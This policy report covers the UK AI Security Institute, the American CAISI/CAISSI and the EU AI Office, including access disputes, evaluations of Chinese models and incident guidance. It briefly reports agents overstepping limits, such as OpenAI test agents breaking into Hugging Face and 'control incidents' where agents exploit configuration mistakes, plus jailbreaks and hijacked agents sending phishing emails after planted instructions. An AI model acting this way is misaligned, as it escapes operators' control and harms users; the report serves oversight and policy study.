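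Chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks stayed in AISI's remit. Kyle also gave AISI a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He told AISI to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

AISI still studies risks other than malicious use of AI, even though its name now includes the word "security". Kyle wrote in his letter that risks may also come from the models themselves if nobody directs them, and that the government cannot ignore this. AISI also continued its work on persuasion, and its large study of political chatbots came out ten months after the change of name.

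Ministers said the change described AISI's existing work more clearly. Kyle added that it matched what the public expected of such a body, though he gave no evidence for this in his letter. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias out of AISI's scope. Other critics suspected the change was a gesture to the Trump administration, since Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit three days before Kyle's announcement.

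The critics are right that the institute's remit no longer covers some work, but the practical loss depends on who took over that work. Kyle said his own department would support work on bias, but that department no longer exists. The fact sheet on its break-up does not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

### Why developers give access

A developer that shares an unreleased model risks a leak or an embarrassing finding just before launch. Developers accept these risks partly because AISI finds faults they have missed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI's pre-deployment tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. A company can fix these before criminals find them, and it doesn't have to pay AISI for the work.

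AISI's links to security agencies are harder for a private tester to match. Its staff work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, on science with both peaceful and military uses. A developer on its own may not know which details would help someone build a weapon.

Cooperation also helps a company's reputation. A company that lets a government body test its model can tell customers and politicians so, and refusal looks bad after an accident. Some cooperation goes beyond testing individual models, such as the AI Security Institute's memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. These benefits explain why voluntary access has worked, but developers can get several of them elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note growing competition from other public bodies and from American non-profits, and a developer that can get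 similar tests at home has less need of the British institute.

If a developer refuses to give AISI access to a model before release, AISI can ask again, ask ministers to intervene, or tell Parliament. It can also test the model after release, as any customer can, though normally with the developer's filters on and too late to affect the launch. If the model is open-weight, it can download the weights. AISI can do neither with a closed model that the developer supplies only to selected partners, and only new legislation could give it a right to demand a copy.

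### The access dispute of September and October 2026

In June, the American government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which barred foreign users from both. AISI had already received Anthropic's models. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with Mythos and Fable before their release.

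On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations but not to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. When asked about Anthropic, the Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

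ITPro reports that De Zoete then wrote to Liam Byrne, the committee chair, about the matter. He said that AISI was in daily contact with Anthropic, and that the company had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. So Anthropic had not singled out AISI, but it had not made an exception for it either, despite their long relationship.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

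An American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra fits that policy only if American agencies had finished with the model first, or if nobody had applied the policy strictly.

It is less certain that the White House caused the decision on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said at the launch that it was working with the American government to expand access to domestic and international partners, which suggests that the government had a say. But the company declined to comment to Politico and, according to Bloomberg, gave AISI no explanation.

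British ministers responded with diplomacy. Narayan later said they had raised access at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US had reversed its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) notes that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

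Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph. The request must have come before the first report, and by 11 October AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for 40 days.

Narayan made the official statement on 12 October at Imperial College London. He said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", and was confident that this would continue. But he added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express reports. The only model he named comes from Google, which Politico had not listed among the companies that received the White House's request. His statement is therefore good evidence that AISI was testing new models again, but weaker evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI had handed over the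 ones they had held back.

The table lists the main American models of 2026 and the evidence on whether AISI received them.

| Model | Developer | Did AISI receive it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Yes | AISI's published results |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | AISI's published results |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Yes, before release | Minister's statement to the Lords |
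| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Yes | AISI's incident report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Yes | AISI's incident report |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Yes, before release | De Zoete's letter |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Not before release | De Zoete's letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Reportedly not before release | Press reports, which Anthropic has not confirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Reportedly not before release | Press reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed |
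| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Yes | Narayan's statement |

Britain got its access back because its government had influence in Washington, and AISI could do little on its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing companies grow, for instance by developing Inspect into an industry standard and helping to set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. AISI could do this whatever the White House decided, but it would need a wider mandate from ministers, and the same specialists would have to do the work. This work would also do little to help ministers find out before a launch what the next model can do.

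### Who regulates AI in Britain

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Without saying yes or no, the minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use and that Britain's expert regulators were best placed to do it (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Her answer describes the British system fairly well, since AISI tests models and gives advice while regulators apply existing law to whatever people do with them.

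Suppose five organisations build products on the same frontier model. AISI may have tested the model for cyber attack or biological risks before any of them bought it. The table shows who would deal with problems in the products.

| Regulator | Product and problem | Existing law | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulator | A recruitment tool uses applicants' personal data unfairly | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act | Order changes, fine the company |
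| Financial regulators | A bank's assistant gives customers poor advice | Financial services law and the regulators' own rules | Restrict the firm's business, fine it |
| Competition and Markets Authority | A shopping assistant misleads buyers about prices | Competition and consumer law | Order changes, fine the company |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | A social network fails to deal with illegal AI-generated images | Online Safety Act | Demand information, fine the company |
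| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Software that reads scans misses tumours | Medical device regulations | Restrict the product or remove it from the market |

Ministers influence these regulators largely by asking. In January 2026 the chancellor and two other ministers wrote to the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, about innovation with AI. The two bodies replied in April with *The Bank and the PRA’s response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026).

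The system leaves a gap above the level of products. None of the five regulators would have clear power to stop a model's release just because AISI had found a dangerous ability in it.

### The National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI measures what a model can do in an attack, and the NCSC tells organisations how to defend themselves. Both also work with developers to strengthen the protections around models.

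The response to Claude Mythos Preview shows how a test result can reach people outside the industry. Within days of AISI's findings, the government sent business leaders an open letter about the threat, and the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, used a letter in the Financial Times to urge organisations to raise their basic level of security. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) describes both letters. A company could act on that advice without knowing anything about the model, for example by installing security updates faster.

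The government has also published a code of practice that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, and then worked with the European standards body ETSI on a global standard that builds on it. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard covers organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it, and work has begun on a way to assess whether they comply. The standard gives companies a common benchmark, but the government's role in writing it does not make it law.

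Neither the NCSC nor AISI is a regulator. Regulators can act when a hospital or an energy company ignores the NCSC's warnings, and the main bill before Parliament concerns those regulators.

### Pending legislation

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Operators would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face higher fines. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November 2026.

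The bill is mainly about organisations that attackers might target, whether or not the attackers use AI. The amendments Narayan announced in his October speech concern AI itself. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, besides incident and near-miss reporting, they are to cover risks from systems that escape their operators' control and to make sure that somebody can properly review serious AI incidents. AISI is working out how to contain such incidents with the NCSC and the culture department, which took over some digital policy in July.

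Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the effect of a reporting duty would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incident". He also pointed out that developers have sometimes discovered incidents only months later. A 24-hour deadline does little in such cases if it starts at discovery. A duty that applied only to hospitals and power companies would also not cover incidents during a developer's own tests, such as the one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

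That incident had already led Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, to write to Narayan on 4 September. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether the government was considering new statutory requirements. Ten days later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further and called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator.

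A single regulator could close the gap above the product level, because it would be responsible for a model before anyone had decided what to use it for. It would also have to take over work from the five regulators in the table or coordinate with them, and it would start without their knowledge of medicine or banking. A new law could instead include measures that don't require a single regulator. In a June Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer asked for statutory principles, an officer responsible for AI in each business, and labelling to help protect creative work.

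The government has not accepted the call for an AI bill, but it has not rejected new law either. Narayan (2026) told Byrne on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which commits them to very little. The amendments to the cyber bill are more definite, but ministers have announced nothing in them that would give AISI a right to see a model.

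The pressure grew at the end of November, when De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which had brought AI that improves itself without human involvement much closer. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that no reliable evidence showed that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

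Burnham presented the letter's conclusions to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage the risks, and developers to report incidents quickly. For now he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. After a suspected AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, his government also promised another amendment to the cyber bill, which would commit ministers to review whether the new security rules should apply to government services too.

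## What has become of the American institute?

The American institute still tests frontier models inside NIST, the federal standards agency, but it has changed its name twice and lost influence to other parts of government. Since June 2026 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, has been responsible for deciding which new models warrant early government access. By November the institute had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its model evaluations, and officials there were reporting informally to the White House.

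### Three names

The Biden administration gave the US AI Safety Institute a broad mandate in 2023, from testing standards to the authentication of AI-generated content. In 2024 the institute ran a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute, and in December its consortium of outside organisations met in person for the first time, according to NIST.

The institute had no part in the Paris AI summit of February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the renaming announcement kept the institute's responsibilities largely the same. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) confirmed.

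The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the new centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). This is accurate for testing. Lutnick's promise that "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*) was not a change either, because the old institute had never regulated anyone.

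The mandate did change in other ways. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It gained the task of assessing foreign models, including for backdoors and foreign propaganda. It also had to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards. The last two duties fit badly with evaluation, because a body that promotes an industry abroad has a reason to prefer some test results to others.

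NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), the consortium now focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption, and its work includes promoting American technology.

Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on the term "super intelligence" led to the latest name change, from CAISI to CAISSI, in October. The mandate hardly changed, since the tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are nearly the same as those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

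### Agreements with developers

Like its British counterpart, CAISI depends on voluntary access agreements. The US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release and to research capabilities and security. Developers may also supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

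CAISI also works with organisations that don't build frontier models. Its February 2025 agreement with Scale AI produced the DualChem chemistry questions. Scale told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject. CAISI has another research agreement, with the non-profit OpenMined.

### Work with other agencies

CAISI coordinates its tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. According to NIST, CAISI also agreed to support evaluations at the procurement stage under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. This arrangement could matter commercially because a federal buyer can turn down a model that does badly in a test, even though CAISI cannot keep that model off the market.

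On 16 October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that they define a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit limits. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

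In a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident the computer system is the target. The British institute's accident in July 2026 would probably qualify as a control incident even though the testers had never written down a ban, because the definition covers implicit limits. But if a criminal had tricked an agent with hidden instructions on a web page, the agencies would treat the agent's actions as instructed and classify the case differently.

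The guidance tells operators to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes. It recommends giving agents as little access as possible, restricting network connections to an approved list, and being able to stop an agent quickly. Operators should notify the government and confirm containment before they restart work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST also plans to revise its general guide to incident response, after a workshop with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from that workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

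### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed published work is about Chinese models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to study them and publish the results.

| Published | Model | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | Behind in performance, cost and security |
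| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability, cyber capability, safeguards | Overall similar to a model six months older; in cyber, to one four months older |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, jointly with AISI | Cyber capability | Best open-weight model, but well behind the newest closed ones |

The largest differences in the September 2025 study were in security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to answer 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent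 phishing emails and stole passwords. The ratio does not show how often agents followed such instructions, which a buyer would also need to know.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were four times as likely as American models to repeat inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support a warning about three DeepSeek models but not a general verdict on foreign AI, since CAISI had tested only one foreign company.

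The May 2026 study has a better design. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old, but CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report, whereas CAISI fixed its set in advance and included private tests that the model could not have seen in training. However, outsiders cannot check the private tests.

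To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted θ into a score like a chess rating. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

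NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives DeepSeek's model 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. Take a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, so that its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5 leads by 460 points, which gives it odds of:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

Odds of 14 to 1 mean a success rate of about 93%. For Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives about 76%.

CAISI's single score gives five fields equal weight, which hides large differences between them. DeepSeek's model scored 90% on a set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On hard hacking challenges it scored 32%, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks, against GPT-5.5's 71%. For judging the risk of cyber attacks, the hacking comparison is more useful than the eight-month average. CAISI also limited the tokens that agents could use, which may have understated every model's abilities,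 though not necessarily by the same amount.

The two DeepSeek studies reached opposite conclusions about price. In 2025, an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's for similar work. In 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI published the 2026 result even though it was unfavorable to American industry, which is some evidence that its political superiors were not choosing the findings.

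Its results for GLM-5.2 also agree fairly well with AISI's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and AISI found the same four-month lag on its short tasks. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, according to NIST (2026), though that matters little once people run the model on their own machines.

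The joint test of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models may therefore be smaller for an ordinary criminal than the scores suggest.

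### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. His administration had argued for months about whether the government should review such models before release. Earlier drafts reportedly gave it 90 days with each one, and the final order reduced this to 30. Mondaq (2026) describes the process, which works as follows:

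1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. They consult NIST and White House officials.
2. A developer that chooses to take part submits a model for evaluation.
3. The NSA's director decides whether the model meets the threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
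5. The developer and the government together select those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 May. If the NSA's director designates the model, the government could have access from 1 April, because the 30 days count back from the release to partners rather than the public release, which might come weeks later. If officials found on 20 April that the model could break into water systems, they could ask for a delay, but the order would not let them impose one.

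The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This limits what officials may do under the order, but Congress could still pass a law creating a licence. National Law Review (2026) therefore slightly overstates the provision when it calls it a prohibition on licensing.

The process may not be fully voluntary in practice. According to Mondaq, developers may feel obliged to take part because refusal could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputation. The government also has other means of pressure, such as export restrictions, which it imposed on two Anthropic models in the same month.

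Other parts of the order create a Treasury-led clearing house where companies and agencies can share information about software vulnerabilities and fix them. They also direct prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but create no new crimes.

### From NIST to the security agencies

NIST had usually been responsible for federal AI benchmarks. Under the order, NIST's director only gives advice, while the NSA makes the decision that triggers government access. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it does not cover the most important test, which is classified.

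There are good reasons to involve the NSA. It knows more about hacking than a standards agency does, and a classified benchmark is harder to game. But because the benchmark is secret, a company just above or below the threshold cannot check the result.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides who meets it, with nobody outside government to catch mistakes. The Treasury and CISA help set the standard, but they are government agencies too. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. She accepts that this would take extra time, which could be a problem when access lasts 30 days at most.

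Liu's other proposal looks easier to adopt. She wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order has no such criteria, although early access could give a bank or security company an advantage over its competitors. Publishing them would return some public work to NIST without revealing the benchmark.

The order also leaves CAISI the important work of testing for biological and chemical risks, which it can still do under its agreements with developers. The NSA's designation depends on cyber capability alone, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

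The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August a White House official said that it was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The official said the agencies had met their deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The tests cover offensive cyber capabilities, and developers can decline them. The government does not seem to have published the text in the following weeks. On 9 October Liu still found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for partners.

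### Closer to the White House

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November published by ABC News, gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and NIST's director has been doing the job in addition to his own.

The Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on AI systems no longer appeared. However, the guidance on incidents came out in October, so only the model evaluations seem to have stopped. In late November the newest item on the centre's page was still July's assessment of GLM-5.2.

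Two former officials said anonymously that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An earlier article in The Information, a technology news site, makes this more plausible. It described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a summary CNA carried on 12 October. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

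Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has reported a case of this, but when the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has happened. A developer that disliked a result could also complain to its contacts in the White House.

Others think the centre could gain attention, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. This argument is reasonable, since a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if it reaches the president's advisers after the model has launched.

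Both readings may be correct, since staff could have more influence over decisions and less freedom to contradict them in public. The centre's $10 million budget was the same as the US AI Safety Institute's in 2024, so any greater influence had not yet brought more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

### The Super Intelligence Force

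On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. This task force of senior officials coordinates federal AI policy and does not test models.

According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's vice chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the director of the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Nobody on the newspaper's list works for NIST, another sign that decisions on AI are now made elsewhere.

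The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, but later if they run from the Force's formal creation. Its reported charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement would be a significant change for an administration that has relied on voluntary measures, including the accord it signed with six technology companies in September.

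Democrats in Congress doubt that the Force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan objected that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. A later president could abolish the Force as easily as Trump created it.

The Justice Department launched its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse or compromise American AI. The task force will work with Clayton and, unlike CAISSI, belongs to a department that can prosecute people.

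### Who regulates AI in the United States

No single American regulator is responsible for AI. The Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair and deceptive business practices in most industries. If a developer advertised a chatbot as unable to help with weapons and CAISI's tests showed otherwise, the Commission could investigate the advertisement as deceptive. CAISI could offer technical evidence, but it could not order the company to withdraw the claim or the chatbot.

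Sector agencies apply their own laws in the same way. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI, and bank supervisors oversee lenders that use it. The Associated Press compares AI with cars, for which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs crash tests, publishes the results and sets binding standards. CAISI can test frontier models, but it has no power to set binding standards for them.

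The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois fill part of that gap. State officials enforce them, and CAISI has no role in deciding whether a developer has broken one.

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a light national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, so the administration turned to executive action. The president's order of December 2025 relies on lawsuits against states and conditions for federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it.

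Mondaq noted in June that states were still passing AI laws despite this pressure, and that companies should expect to deal with both state and federal governments. If Congress overrode the state frontier laws without replacing them with other duties, developers would still have to obey consumer and product law. But they would no longer have an American legal duty to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and CAISI's access to their models would still depend on their consent.

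## What changes when the body that evaluates models also enforces the law?

Since 2 August 2026, the European AI Office has been able to make developers hand over documents and open their models to testing. The British and American institutes have to ask for both. The Office can also order changes, remove a model from the EU market and fine the company. In the first four months it sent companies questions, and the Commission announced no evaluation, order or fine.

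### The Office and its staff

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, and is not an independent agency. The AI Act gives the Commission its powers over models, and the Office exercises them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, is politically responsible for the Office.

In May 2024, the Commission planned an Office of more than 140 staff in five units, including one for AI safety and one for regulation and compliance. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a total of 140 staff in June 2026, including 40 working on AI safety. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The two figures count slightly different groups, but the regulator probably has fewer specialists in frontier models than the British adviser.

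The Office therefore relies on outside help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance. Five lots covered particular risks, such as cyber attack and loss of control, and a sixth covered software for testing agents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports DG CONNECT on cyber questions, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. By September 2026 the Commission was also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

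The European Commission can have outside experts run an official evaluation on its behalf. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets it choose them through an open call, from its scientific panel or by ordinary procurement. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contract they had with the model's developer, or with another developer, during at least the previous twelve months. Such a contract does not automatically rule an expert out. A strict reading of independence would leave few candidates, because the organisations that know how to test frontier models often work for the companies that build them.

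### From a question to a fine

| Step | Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Require documents and other information needed to check compliance |
| Evaluation | 92 | Require access to the model and test it |
| Mitigation | 93 | Require the developer to reduce a systemic risk |
| Restriction | 93 | Restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it |
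| Fine | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If the Office suspects that a model on the EU market is much better at hacking than its developer has reported, it can begin with an informal dialogue. It can then send a request with a deadline and a notice of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model. It can ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. This access can go beyond what the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the testers' activity, to keep the test questions secret from the developer.

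If a test raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk, for example with stronger filters. The developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding. If that fails, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model. In an urgent case, it can block a model before opening formal proceedings, based on a provisional finding that the developer has broken the law.

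The 3% limit exceeds the €15 million limit once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation, as well as for breaking the duties, but only if the conduct is intentional or negligent. It first sends preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine.

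### The scientific panel

A panel of independent experts can prompt the Office to act. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 members in June, most of whom work in universities. They can issue a formal alert about a model by simple majority. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and require measures, and can lead it to designate the model as posing systemic risk.

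The panel can also ask for information about a model if a third of its members (20 people at full strength) back the request. It cannot order anything. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The agenda included whether people can still monitor what new models are doing.

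### The Code of Practice

The AI Act broadly states the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns those duties into working procedures. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

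About two dozen companies were on the first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on that list. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has over 180 signatories, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but it does not cover the testing of frontier models.

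The safety and security chapter asks developers to do the following:

- **Set limits in advance.** The developer writes a framework that says how it will measure each systemic risk and what level it will accept.
- **Examine each model.** It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
- **Bring in outsiders.** Independent evaluators test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.
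- **Report to the AI Office.** The developer normally sends a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release.
- **Protect the model.** Security measures must guard the weights against outside thieves and disloyal staff.
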